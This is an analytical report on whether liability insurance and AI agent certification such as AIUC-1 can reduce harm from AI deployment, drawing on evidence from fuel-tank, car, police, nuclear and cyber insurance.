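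AIUC has some outside checks. Researchers from MIT, MITRE and Stanford helped develop the standard, and Schellman and BSI have reputations to protect. The consortium behind it includes JP Morgan, which buys AI agents and so should want a strict test, but it also includes Salesforce, which sells them. In January 2026, AIUC added requirements specific to voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a month before ElevenLabs announced its policy. A standard for voice agents needs such rules, and ElevenLabs was probably the best source of advice on them, but it also had the most to gain from rules it could meet.

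An outsider could settle much of this by re-running a random sample of the tests on certified products and publishing the results, but nobody seems to have done so. A state-licensed verifier could lose its licence for careless testing, but only insurers and customers can hold AIUC to account.

### Whether certified companies are safer

ElevenLabs was the first company to earn the certificate, and it is unclear how many have followed. Even if many have, that wouldn't show that certification reduces harm, because careful companies are the most likely to apply and to pass.

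Suppose that, over a year, 2% of certified vendors and 6% of the others have a serious claim. AIUC could say that its certificate cuts claims by two-thirds. But if the certified vendors had good security teams before they applied, their rate might have been 2% even without the audit. The certificate would still help the insurer pick better customers, but it would not have made the public any safer.

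The small number of vendors is a further obstacle. A study would need about 370 in each group to reliably detect a gap between 2% and 6%. It would also have to account for differences in vendors' size and in what their agents do, since an agent that gives financial advice is riskier than one that books restaurant tables.

AIUC could learn more from its records by comparing each vendor's first test score with its score after repairs, using scenarios the vendor hadn't seen. A drop in failures from 8% to 2% would be good evidence that the process improves products, regardless of which vendors apply. It would not prove that lawsuits or losses fall by the same amount, but this evidence would be available within months, while claims data will take years.

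### The 90% estimate and the coalition behind it

Trout and colleagues want the rest of the industry to build similar checks. Their report's 37 authors include people affiliated with the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon and the research organisation RAND, as well as one each from Anthropic and OpenAI. They don't necessarily endorse every claim in the report, and none of them speaks for an employer.

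The report's best-known figure is that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents sits in silent cover. The figure comes from a fact sheet by Aon, three of whose staff co-wrote the report, though CSIS and the press credited it to AIUC. The report doesn't show how the figure was calculated. It dates the figure to March 2026, but its bibliography gives December 31, 2025 as the date the fact sheet was consulted, so the figure may come from a later edition.

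The percentage depends heavily on what counts as exposure. Suppose insurers have sold 200,000 ordinary policies that don't mention AI, each with a $1 million limit, and 1,000 AI policies with a $10 million limit. If exposure means the most they could have to pay, 95% of it is silent. But if they expect AI losses of $50 a year on each ordinary policy and $20,000 on each AI policy, only a third of the expected losses are silent. The general point is still very likely right, since AI policies are new and ordinary business policies are widespread. The share will also fall as insurers add exclusions, even if no business buys any new cover.

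Some people in the industry called the report's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Dattani answered that businesses "cannot adopt AI unless they know the risk has been quantified and managed". This claim is too strong, because most small American businesses were already using generative AI in 2025, with silent cover at best. A survey cited in the report gives some support to a milder version, since about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over worries about errors.

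AIUC also estimates that poor insurance could cost the US economy some $200 billion over ten years. It started with an International Monetary Fund forecast of the gains from AI, which depends on a score for how prepared each country is. It then assumed that good insurance would raise the American score from 0.77 to 0.79 and bad insurance would lower it to 0.71. The $200 billion is the difference between the two outcomes, so it depends almost entirely on how much AIUC assumed insurance would change the score.

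### A shared record of AI failures

The report's proposal for an incident database has better support, partly because the report's own attempt to measure AI failures shows how poor the public data is. AIUC combined lawsuits, press reports, account bans and other signs of trouble into one index and compared it with an index of AI use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents rose nearly fourfold and use about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. But account bans also rise when a company looks harder for misuse, and businesses rarely publicise their own failures. Trout and colleagues call the result directional and not definitive. Public databases also rarely record what an incident cost, which insurers need to know to set prices.

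One proposal is for insurers to pool their claims records with public reports in a standard format. If a restaurant's voice agent gave a diner a wrong answer about pesto because its allergen list was old, the entry would record the type of agent, its model and version, the injury, the $90,000 cost and the cause. Ten similar entries from different insurers would give all of them reason to ask restaurants how they update their menus, whereas an insurer that saw only one such claim might treat it as bad luck.

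Insurers have often kept such data to themselves because it helps them price better than rivals. Trout and colleagues think this advantage will be short-lived in AI, where last year's losses are a poor guide to this year's systems. American law allows insurers to pool claims data, so the main obstacle is competition. Some failures will also go unnoticed, because an agent can keep working normally while giving plausible wrong answers.

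Data on near misses is harder to collect because companies gain little by reporting them. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging findings to avoid lawsuits. They therefore want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents, and NIST to consider running a voluntary, anonymous database for the rest. CSIS also recommends a database at NIST, modelled on the system American pilots use to report safety problems, and considers it the cheapest of its four proposals.

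A voluntary database would still miss many of the companies with the most to hide. AIUC could publish anonymous failure rates from its quarterly tests, broken down by type of agent, without waiting for a law. These rates would help other insurers set prices and help buyers judge how hard the tests are to pass.

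## Whether insurance has reduced harm in other industries

AIUC's argument that insurers can make AI safer applies an older claim about insurance in general. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for that claim in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), which argues that private insurers can do some of a safety regulator's work and sometimes do it better. Ten years later, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied that insurers seldom do this work. Abraham expects, as does Sharkey, that AI cover will become widely available, so he doubts only that it will make buyers safer.

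### What the two sides disagree about

In a shorter version of their article, published by the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue give two reasons for insurers to want safer customers. First, an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from rivals. Second, once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps the money it would have spent on any loss that is prevented.

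Insurers may also know better than their customers which precautions work. A homeowner knows whether the house has sprinklers, but probably not how much sprinklers reduce the chance of a serious fire. An insurer that knows this can offer a discount for sprinklers and let the homeowner decide, whereas a building code usually requires the same of everyone. Discounts can also pay for precautions that protect other people. LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car, also deters thieves from stealing cars without it. A car owner has little reason to pay for the neighbours' protection, but an insurer that covers many of the neighbours has more, and insurers often gave a 20% discount for fitting LoJack.

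Insurers have tools other than prices. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven ways liability insurers regulate, including contract design, research, and dealings with public regulators.

Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers use these tools, but argue that most of the tools only offset risk that insurance itself creates. Suppose a restaurant has a 1% yearly chance of a kitchen fire when the owner would bear the whole loss. With full cover and no checks, the owner cleans the extractor hood less often and the chance rises to 2%. The insurer then sends an inspector, and the chance falls to 1.5%. The inspection has made the kitchen safer, but insurance would reduce harm overall only if the chance fell below 1%.

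*The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that insurers as a group can gain from keeping risks high. If insurers earn 5% of premiums as profit, and claims and premiums both halve across the market, their profits halve too. A single insurer can still gain from safer customers by undercutting its rivals. Car insurers' long campaign for airbags is some evidence against the paper's argument.

### Trout's test and a firm that can't pay

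Trout, who works for AIUC, offers a test that both sides could accept. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's pressure on customers outweighs the moral hazard that the cover creates, so that they take more care than they would under lawsuits, competition and self-interest alone. Insurance can therefore help most where firms would otherwise take too little care.

The standard example is a judgment-proof firm, which has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. A hypothetical firm has $10 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. A precaution that costs $0.3 million a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $0.5 million of harm a year, so it is worth the money. But without insurance the firm can lose at most its $10 million, so the precaution saves it an average of only $0.05 million a year, and the firm skips it.

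If the firm buys full cover at a risk-based price, its premium equals its expected claims. The precaution cuts that premium from $1 million to $0.5 million, so the firm pays for the precaution. If the insurer charges every customer the same, the precaution doesn't lower the firm's premium, and the firm skips it again.

| The firm's cover | What the precaution saves the firm each year | Does it spend the $0.3 million? |
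|---|---|---|
| None | $0.05 million | No |
| Full, at a risk-based price | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Full, at a flat price | Nothing | No |
| $25 million limit, at a risk-based price | $0.175 million | No |

Flat-price cover can lead to more harm than no cover. If the precaution cost only $0.04 million, the uninsured firm would pay for it and the firm with flat-price cover would not, so insurance would double the chance of disaster.

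A low limit also weakens the insurer's influence. With a $25 million limit, the precaution cuts the premium by $0.125 million and protects $0.05 million of the firm's own money, which together are still less than the precaution costs. The firm would break even only at a limit of $50 million, about the highest that any insurer advertises for AI.

The firm also has no financial reason to buy the cover. Full cover plus the precaution costs $0.8 million a year, while going uninsured costs $0.1 million on average. It will buy only if a law, a lender or a customer requires it to. American law requires cover for fuel tanks, nuclear reactors and, in nearly every state, cars. Trout proposes a similar requirement for the largest AI developers.

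Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders. He expects it to help much less with small risks and with harm from a firm's products, because the market already punishes firms for those. For example, a restaurant would lose business if its chatbot poisoned diners.

### Fuel tanks: risk-based prices against a flat fee

*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) applies the judgment-proof argument to underground fuel tanks. Fines do little to deter a small filling station, because the owner can declare bankruptcy after a leak, whereas an insurer collects the expected cost in advance through premiums.

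Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners either to buy at least $1 million of cover for leaks or to join a state fund that offered the same. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana all set up funds. Owners typically paid $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and a fuel tax covered most of the rest. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax, but Michigan closed its fund, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

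Private insurers based their prices on risk. In 2004, Zurich charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. In 1997, one insurer would not cover a typical set of bare steel tanks from 1975.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Sites with a leak each year, 1990–94 | Sites with a leak each year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
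|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51% | 2.56% | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23% | 2.82% | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62% | 1.84% | 49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by about 1.5 percentage points more than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues estimate that this difference avoided more than 3,000 leaks and about $400 million in cleanup costs over eight years. Their estimate assumes that, without private insurance, Michigan's rate would have fallen by as many percentage points as Illinois's, although Michigan started with a higher rate and older tanks. If Michigan's rate would instead have fallen by the same proportion as Illinois's, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, still a large effect.

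The way leaks fell also fits the explanation. Stations closed at about the same rate in Michigan and Illinois, but those that closed in Michigan had been the leakier ones, which accounts for about half of the difference between the two states. The other half came from stations that stayed open, where Michigan's owners got rid of more of their old tanks. For a station with three 25-year-old tanks, replacing them a year early saved about $3,300 in premiums and cost the owner about $2,700.

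Owners with private insurance may not have reported every leak, since reporting one raised the premium by 10% to 20%. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because the penalty for hiding a leak was $11,000 a day and inspectors checked the site whenever an owner removed a tank. The researchers wanted others to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

This study is the strongest evidence that insurers' prices can prevent accidents, but it compares two kinds of cover. Station owners in all three states had insurance, so the study doesn't show whether they took more care than uninsured owners would have. The law also added to the insurers' influence, because an owner no insurer would accept could not legally keep the tanks in use.

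An official at the Environmental Protection Agency told the researchers that state funds that could refuse to pay owners who broke the tank rules didn't necessarily do so, because the public needed the site cleaned up. AIUC's insurers would face a similar choice about whether to pay if a voice agent leaked customers' addresses after failing a test.

### Compulsory car insurance and road deaths

Car insurance allows a comparison closer to the one in Trout's test, because many drivers had no cover until the law required it. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Most states made liability cover compulsory during that period, though not all in the same year.

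In theory, compulsory car insurance laws could raise or lower the number of deaths. Drivers with few assets can't pay much in damages if they are sued, so requiring them to buy insurance makes them pay towards the harm they might cause. But drivers who buy insurance only because the law requires it have less to lose in a crash than before, and may drive less carefully.

The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that their direct effect was slightly fewer deaths over the whole period and slightly more within four years of a new law, but neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero.

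They also estimated the effect of insurance itself, using only the changes in cover that the laws had caused. Other changes could distort the estimate, since people may buy cover because the roads are dangerous. Each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers led to about 2% more deaths.

These results are hard to reconcile, because a 2.4-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers should have meant about 5% more deaths, but the direct comparison shows no clear rise. One possible reason is that drivers who stayed uninsured were now breaking the law, so they drove more carefully to avoid notice. The 2% figure is reasonable evidence of moral hazard among drivers, but an unreliable estimate of its size.

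Cohen and Dehejia also found about 6% more deaths where "no-fault" laws limited drivers' liability for the crashes they caused. Liability therefore seems to affect how people drive, even though careless drivers also risk their own lives. The owner of a company that deploys a chatbot doesn't face that risk, so insurance could reduce the company's care more than it reduces a driver's.

### Police departments and their insurers

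American cities, not individual officers, usually pay when someone wins a police misconduct lawsuit. The largest cities mostly bear these costs themselves. Many smaller ones join risk pools, in which cities share losses, and about 30% of mid-sized cities buy commercial insurance directly, according to the LPE Project, a site about law and political economy.

In *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), the University of Chicago law professor John Rappaport summarises his research on how insurers influence police departments. Insurers write departmental policies, including a Travelers pamphlet on how to carry out a lawful strip search. They help pay for simulators that train officers in the use of force, and they send auditors on patrol. One insurer sent staff incognito to bars where officers drink, to listen to the gossip. Some departments have dismissed officers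 and chiefs at an insurer's demand, and a few towns closed their police forces after losing cover.

This is good evidence that insurers can change what a customer does, which no one has yet shown for AI. It doesn't establish that misconduct falls, because Rappaport's research was qualitative and he left the overall effect to later studies. *Law Enforcement and Liability Insurance* (2026), an article from the American law firm Farella Braun + Martel, says that reliance on insurance "may actually reduce" misconduct, a more cautious claim than some advocates make.

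Rappaport also found limits to insurers' influence. A small town pays too little in premiums to justify individual advice or monitoring, and it has too few claims for the insurer to tell whether its officers are careful or lucky. Some insurers sold such towns policies with no deductible. Insurers have trouble with wrongful convictions even among larger customers, because lawsuits over them are rare and arrive years after the misconduct. An insurer could easily check whether a department records interrogations, which helps prevent false confessions, yet Rappaport knew of none that charged more to departments that don't.

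Clark (2026), in *Municipal Liability Insurance as Police Oversight*, measured what happened when Vallejo, California, changed its insurance. The city had belonged to a risk pool that charged its members mainly by payroll, so a department with many lawsuits paid much the same rate as a careful one. In 2017, its police settlements made up more than 28% of the pool's payments. The pool then decided to raise the amount the city had to pay on each claim from $500,000 to $2.5 million. Vallejo left in July 2018 and bought insurance on the market with a $2 million deductible, at more than double the yearly cost.

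Clark used 893 other Californian police agencies to predict how many violent crimes Vallejo would have solved if it had not changed its insurance. The city solved about 34 a month before the switch, and from about the eighth month after it, roughly 30 more a month than predicted. Clark ran the same calculation on 248 agencies that had not changed their insurance, and only one showed a larger gain. Complaints about Vallejo's officers fell from 34 in 2018 to 11 in 2019.

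Police can solve more crimes without committing less misconduct, and two years of complaints are too few to show a trend. The prediction may be too low. Clark stopped the comparison at the end of 2019 partly because the model's later predictions became implausible for a count of crimes, which suggests they were falling steeply. Vallejo also appointed a risk manager at the time of the switch, so the insurer may not deserve all the credit.

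The $2 million deductible makes it even harder to credit the result to an insurer. Vallejo bore four times as much of each large claim as before, so its managers had more reason to supervise officers even without any involvement from the new insurer. The city may have benefited from having less insurance.

### Nuclear insurers and their few customers

American law requires operators of commercial reactors to carry liability insurance. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes insurers that inspect plants, rate their safety and run accreditation programmes for operators. A group of insurers shares some of the risk through American Nuclear Insurers, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by its customers, covers another part. These customers pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to want the others inspected strictly.

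Trout credits insurers with part of a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants. He also praises their pricing in the 1970s, when they estimated the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year and a government report estimated it at 1 in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that would mean one incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and one every 200 years by the government's. The insurers' figure turned out to be roughly right, though the two estimates may not have been for the same kind of event.

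Nobody can compare insured reactors with uninsured ones, because every operator must have cover. Federal regulators also inspected the reactors throughout, and Trout describes the insurers' work as a supplement to public efforts. The nuclear record shows that insurers can assess a rare danger without much claims data, but it does not show how many accidents they prevented.

The United States has fewer than a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites, and the premium for each can pay for visits by engineers. A restaurant, by contrast, can add a chatbot to its website in an afternoon without telling its insurer. Trout makes the better comparison, between nuclear power and the handful of companies that build the most powerful AI models.

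### Fire codes and crash tests

Insurers have also influenced safety by paying for rules and tests that apply to everyone. Fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still drafts many of the fire codes used in the United States. Insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code and set prices to match, according to CSIS. Insurers' expertise shaped the codes, but the codes are binding only where a state or local government adopts them, so a fall in fires can't be credited to insurers alone.

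Crash-test ratings work without legal force. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, which tests new cars and publishes the results. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that the institute's ratings appeared long before the government's and often cover more. Buyers can use the ratings to choose a safer car, which gives manufacturers a reason to build one. By contrast, insurers lobbied for airbags, and a law then required them.

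Trout says insurers contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile driven over the twentieth century. Better roads, seat-belt laws and emergency medicine also contributed, and he doesn't separate their effects. Insurers may have made cars safer while their policies made some drivers more careless. If AI follows the same pattern, insurers could do more good by testing AI products and publishing the results than by monitoring each business that uses those products.

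### How AI deployers compare

Four conditions recur in these cases, though no industry met them all.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer can measure the risk | Fuel tanks, by age and material | Police work behind wrongful convictions |
| The price depends on care | Michigan's private tank policies | State tank funds, Vallejo's old risk pool |
| Losses happen often enough to learn from | Fuel leaks | Reactor accidents, lawsuits against small towns |
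| There are few policyholders to inspect | Reactors | Cars, fuel tanks |

Insurance reduced harm from fuel tanks and nuclear reactors, to the extent that it did, for opposite reasons. Michigan had about 26,000 fuel tank sites, far too many to study closely, but an insurer could learn most of what it needed from a form. Reactors are hard to assess and accidents are rare, but there are few enough reactors to inspect thoroughly. Organizations that deploy AI are numerous, like filling stations, and hard to assess, like reactors.

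Trout argues that AI is easier to measure than nuclear power was, because testers can attack a live system cheaply. This is true of a vendor's product but less true of each deployer's version, which can fail because of something as simple as an outdated allergen list. A vendor can also replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, whereas a steel tank corrodes slowly enough that its age remains informative about its risk for decades.

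Prices for AI cover depend only partly on how careful the customer is, because Munich Re bases its prices on a system's measured performance but Testudo does not. Insurers also still have too few AI losses to learn from. The underwriters in the Lloyd's survey had seen few AI claims of any kind, whereas Michigan had more than 1,600 leaks a year before its reform.

The hardest obstacle may be that the risk is spread across so many policyholders that each one saves little by reducing it. Suppose a restaurant's chatbot has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $90,000 allergy claim, for an expected cost of $90 a year. If testing the chatbot on every dish halves the risk, even a perfectly risk-based premium falls by only $45, which won't pay for an afternoon of testing. Ben-Shahar and Logue report a similar pattern in workplace injury insurance, where the evidence that risk-based prices improve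 safety is strongest for larger firms.

A vendor that supplies the same chatbot to 10,000 restaurants could prevent an average of $450,000 in claims a year by fixing the fault once. But contracts usually cap a vendor's liability at a year's fees, so the restaurants and their insurers pay most of those claims, and the vendor's premium barely reflects them.

Tank insurers influenced the equipment owners bought, without insuring its manufacturers, by charging less for double-walled tanks. Over 30 years the lower premiums were worth more than $5,300 to the owner, while the better tank cost at most about $3,000 extra. A restaurant's insurer could likewise take $45 off the premium for any chatbot that passes an independent allergy test. Few owners would notice the saving, but a chatbot vendor could advertise it to all 10,000 of them.

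## Cyber insurance and the security of policyholders

Insurers might offer a discount for a tested chatbot, as they once did for computer security. In the late 1990s AIG took 25% off the premium if a customer's security had passed an audit by the National Computer Security Association. According to *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024), most insurers stopped checking security so closely as the market grew, then tightened their demands after heavy losses.

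People in the industry cite cyber insurance most often as the precedent for AI. According to CSIS, Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on AI exclusions, told an interviewer that insurers had removed cyber losses from their general policies, built a new product for them, and were now following the "same playbook" with AI.

### From audits to short questionnaires

The first cyber policies appeared around 1997, and their inventors disagreed about what they were insuring. An executive at Chubb expected claims over what companies published online. At AIG, Ty Sagalow wanted to cover income lost when attackers knocked a company's website offline. AIG had no data on such attacks, so it treated them like fires and assumed how often they would happen and how long they would last. Sagalow later called the result "a complete guess". AIG reportedly sold about $100 million of this cover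 at a profit, with claims amounting to only 11% of premiums.

These insurers inspected their customers closely. Hiscox assessed the security of a customer and its internet provider before deciding whether to sell a policy. The broker InsureTrust tested clients' networks and told them how to rebuild them. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best-performing companies spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on helping clients avoid losses. At 30 cents, a $500,000 premium pays for a $150,000 security project, while a restaurant's $2,000 premium pays for a few hours of a consultant's time.

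The cyber insurance market grew after California passed a law in 2002 that made companies tell people when their personal data leaked. Victims could now sue, and insurers began to cover the lawsuits (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*). More than half of the American states had similar laws by 2007. Over the same years, the Insurance Services Office added exclusions for electronic data and cyber losses to its standard general liability policy, which gave businesses another reason to buy separate cover.

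Large breaches at Target, Sony Pictures, Anthem and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers more losses to learn from and showed how little cover was available. Before its 2013 breach, Target had assembled only $100 million of cover from several insurers, and some insurers had turned it away. Afterwards, the most cover a large company could usually buy fell from between $300 million and $350 million to about $250 million.

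Cyber insurance was still very profitable in 2018, when the median loss ratio for American cyber policies was 35%, compared with 62% for property and casualty insurance as a whole, according to the broker Aon. Profits attracted new insurers, and competition weakened their checks on applicants' security. Companies bought from whichever insurer had the shortest questionnaire and required the fewest precautions, a process that Woods and Wolff call a race to the bottom.

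Many older policies still didn't mention cyber losses. In July 2019 Lloyd's of London told its insurers that every policy must say whether it covered or excluded cyber losses, starting with property policies in January 2020. The order made it clearer who would pay for an attack, but by itself it did little to improve policyholders' security, because an insurer could comply by adding an exclusion without asking the customer any questions.

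### Ransomware and stricter conditions

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. Data thieves had mostly attacked large companies that stored many customers' payment card details, but ransomware gangs attacked businesses of every size. Insurers did not foresee the surge in claims in 2019 and 2020. The median loss ratio among the largest American cyber insurers rose from 23.4% in 2018 to 76.9% in 2021, according to Woods and Wolff, and AIG's claims in 2021 were 131% of its premiums. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

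Insurers also became stricter about whom they would cover. Some would sell only to companies with multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, and endpoint detection, which monitors each computer for signs of an attack. Allianz refused to insure an airport partly because staff could log in remotely without multi-factor authentication, according to Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, a report for the Geneva Association. Newer firms scanned customers' systems from the internet and warned them about weaknesses. One reported a 65% drop in ransomware claims between April and September 2020 after sending these warnings, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much of the drop the warnings caused.

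By 2022 insurers were making money again. Woods and Wolff list premiums and loss ratios for the largest American cyber insurers, and give figures for both 2021 and 2022 for 13 of them. Multiplying each insurer's premiums by its loss ratio gives a rough estimate of its claims.

| 13 large American cyber insurers | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $3.2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Estimated claims | $2.1 billion | $2.2 billion |
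| Combined loss ratio | 66% | 53% |

Premiums rose by about a third while claims stayed nearly level, so the recovery came mainly from charging more or selling more. If the insurers had more customers in 2022, claims per customer may well have fallen, but the stricter conditions would be only one possible reason. Woods and Wolff note that the war in Ukraine may have disrupted the ransomware gangs, and they think it is too early to say what caused the improvement.

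### Schwarcz and Wolff's argument

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped insurers would use their claims records to learn which precautions worked, then reward customers for taking them. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that this plan failed at every step.

Cyber insurance started with a shortage of data. Companies had to report leaks of personal information, but usually not ransomware, espionage or attacks that took a website offline, and most kept quiet about these to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. The data insurers did collect went out of date because attackers changed their methods.

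Insurers also couldn't see how well a customer was protected. They relied on questionnaires that asked, for example, whether the company used multi-factor authentication. A wholesaler could truthfully answer yes and still have an old administrator account that needed only a password. Finding that account required a technical inspection, which cost money and annoyed customers, and brokers could take them to a competitor.

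Insurers couldn't measure security well, so most based their prices on revenue and industry. As a result, a company that spent more on security often saved nothing on its premium.

Insurers might still have required the right precautions without pricing them accurately, but they often lacked evidence about which worked best. Their claims files didn't always record which safeguards a company had in place when attackers got in.

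Lawyers are one reason for these gaps. After a breach, the insurer typically gives the customer access to a law firm that oversees the investigation, and some lawyers don't want the findings written down or shared because people harmed by the breach might use them in court. Trout reports that lawyers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked. If investigators trace the wholesaler's breach to its old administrator account but can't share that finding, the wholesaler may never learn the cause, and the insurer can't warn other customers.

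A 2015 Ponemon Institute study, which Schwarcz and Wolff cite, put a company's average legal costs after a breach at $1.07 million, compared with $990,000 for detecting and investigating it. Lawyers who limited those legal costs reduced the insurer's losses, whether or not anyone fixed the account. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers helped customers limit their liability but did little to make their systems more secure.

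### What surveys and claims data show

Their conclusion fits the period before 2019 better than the years since. In a 2024 survey by Delinea, a security software company, about 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved their cover. Sophos, another security company, found that 76% had increased their security spending to apply. Both companies benefit if people believe insurers require such products, but the surveys are still reasonable evidence that insurers changed what customers bought.

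It is harder to show that the spending prevented attacks. Pain and Romanosky cite a study in which companies that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were significantly less likely to make a breach claim. But those companies probably also update their software promptly and train their staff, which could explain the difference. Claims data are more useful for identifying the weaknesses that attackers exploit. The insurer Coalition traced 45% of its 2024 ransomware claims to break-ins through virtual private networks, which staff use to reach company systems from outside, and 18% to remote desktop software. Insurers can find many such entry points by scanning from the internet, without a questionnaire.

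Ransomware also frightened companies that had no insurance. Many firms that added multi-factor authentication in 2021 might have done so anyway, because they had read about attacks or because a large client insisted. Comparing insured firms with uninsured ones should help separate the insurers' influence from these other pressures, but such comparisons have produced conflicting results.

### Insured and uninsured firms

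Forrester's *The State Of Cyber Insurance, 2025* (2025) reports that large companies with standalone cyber policies have fewer breaches than others and respond to them quickly. In *Ahead of the Breach*, however, Oyima-Antseleve (2023) found that among the 1,500 large American companies in a stock market index, those with insurance tended to have higher risk profiles and more breaches. Oyima-Antseleve concluded that they were using insurance as a substitute for security.

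According to a poster by Oyima-Antseleve, a regression on 547 observations put an insured company's odds of a breach at about 2.6 times those of an uninsured one, with a plausible range from barely above 1 to about 6.6. Security scores had no measurable link to breaches in the same regression. The vendor of those scores says that companies with its lowest grade are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those with its highest, so the sample was probably too small to show much.

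Both comparisons also depend on who buys insurance. Suppose cover has no effect on security, and half of all firms have a 6% yearly chance of a breach while the other half have a 2% chance. If 70% of the riskier firms and 30% of the safer ones buy cover, 4.8% of insured firms have a breach each year, compared with 3.2% of uninsured firms. If insurers turn away most of the riskier firms, so that 30% of them and 70% of the safer firms are insured, the two breach rates swap. Forrester and Oyima-Antseleve could therefore both have accurate data even if insurance had no effect in either case.

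Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen got closer to an answer using records of American policies sold through one large broker between 2019 and 2022, and summarized the results in Pain and Romanosky's report. Firms with past incidents or poor security scores were more likely to buy, as one would expect from adverse selection. Surveys from 2021 and 2022 let Ning distinguish firms that meant to apply from those that got cover. A firm's answers about its own security affected whether it got cover. An outside vendor's security score had no measurable effect on whether a firm got cover and no meaningful effect on premiums. Insurers limited their risk mainly by restricting how much cover they sold, especially to large firms.

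These results support Schwarcz and Wolff on pricing. They also ease the worry that insurance makes firms riskier, because Ning found no evidence of this in firms' security scores or incidents after they bought it. However, the results do not show that firms became safer. Any carelessness that insurance encouraged may have roughly offset the benefits of insurers' demands, or both effects may have been small.

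*MythBusters* (2026), a study by the insurance broker Marsh and researchers at St. Gallen, followed Marsh clients with less than $1 billion in revenue for more than a decade. It compared firms that bought cyber cover with similar firms that didn't, before and after the purchase. The two groups had similar ransomware rates beforehand, and the study found no evidence that buying cover raised the risk of an attack. But it assumed that clients used only one broker. If some of the "uninsured" firms had bought cover elsewhere, any difference between the groups would look smaller than it was.

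Some critics argue that insurers encourage ransomware by reimbursing ransoms, a concern CSIS attributes to Schwarcz and Wolff. The Marsh result doesn't rule this out. If gangs choose victims without knowing who has insurance, but earn more because insurers pay, they will attack more firms, insured or not. Both groups would then face the same higher risk, and comparing them would show no difference.

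Renewal dates would allow a better test of insurers' conditions. Suppose an insurer began to require multi-factor authentication for policies starting after January 1, 2021. Customers with January renewals would have to comply about 11 months before those with December renewals, and a firm's renewal month probably has little to do with its security. The alarm over ransomware would have affected both groups equally, so any difference in attacks during 2021 would be good evidence of the requirement's effect. Insurers and brokers have the records to make this comparison.

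### Why conditions have more force than discounts

Pain and Romanosky give an example of why lower premiums do so little to encourage spending on security. A customer is unlikely to spend $100,000 on security to save $10,000 on a policy that pays at most $100,000. An insurer's refusal to provide coverage can be much more persuasive. If a client worth $2 million a year requires its suppliers to have cyber insurance, a supplier has good reason to spend the $100,000 to qualify.

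The condition has this force only if the supplier can't find a less strict insurer. Before 2019 it usually could. After the ransomware losses, many insurers raised prices and demanded more controls at about the same time, so suppliers had fewer alternatives. The shared losses gave insurers back a reason to be strict that competition had removed.

Customers may also fail to use help that insurers offer without conditions. In a survey cited by Pain and Romanosky, nearly a third of respondents didn't know that their cyber policy included free risk management services. Others fear that what they reveal to the insurer will raise their premium or reduce their cover. A restaurant owner might refuse a free chatbot test for the same reason.

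### How AI differs from cyber risk

Some AI failures are harder to hide than a cyberattack. A company can restore its files after a ransomware attack and tell nobody, but a chatbot's wrong answer goes to someone outside the company. The passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot misled had the evidence and took the airline to a tribunal. But a job applicant rejected by faulty screening software may never learn that software made the decision. Schwarcz and Wolff add that when criminals use AI to write malware, neither the victim nor its insurer may ever know AI was involved.

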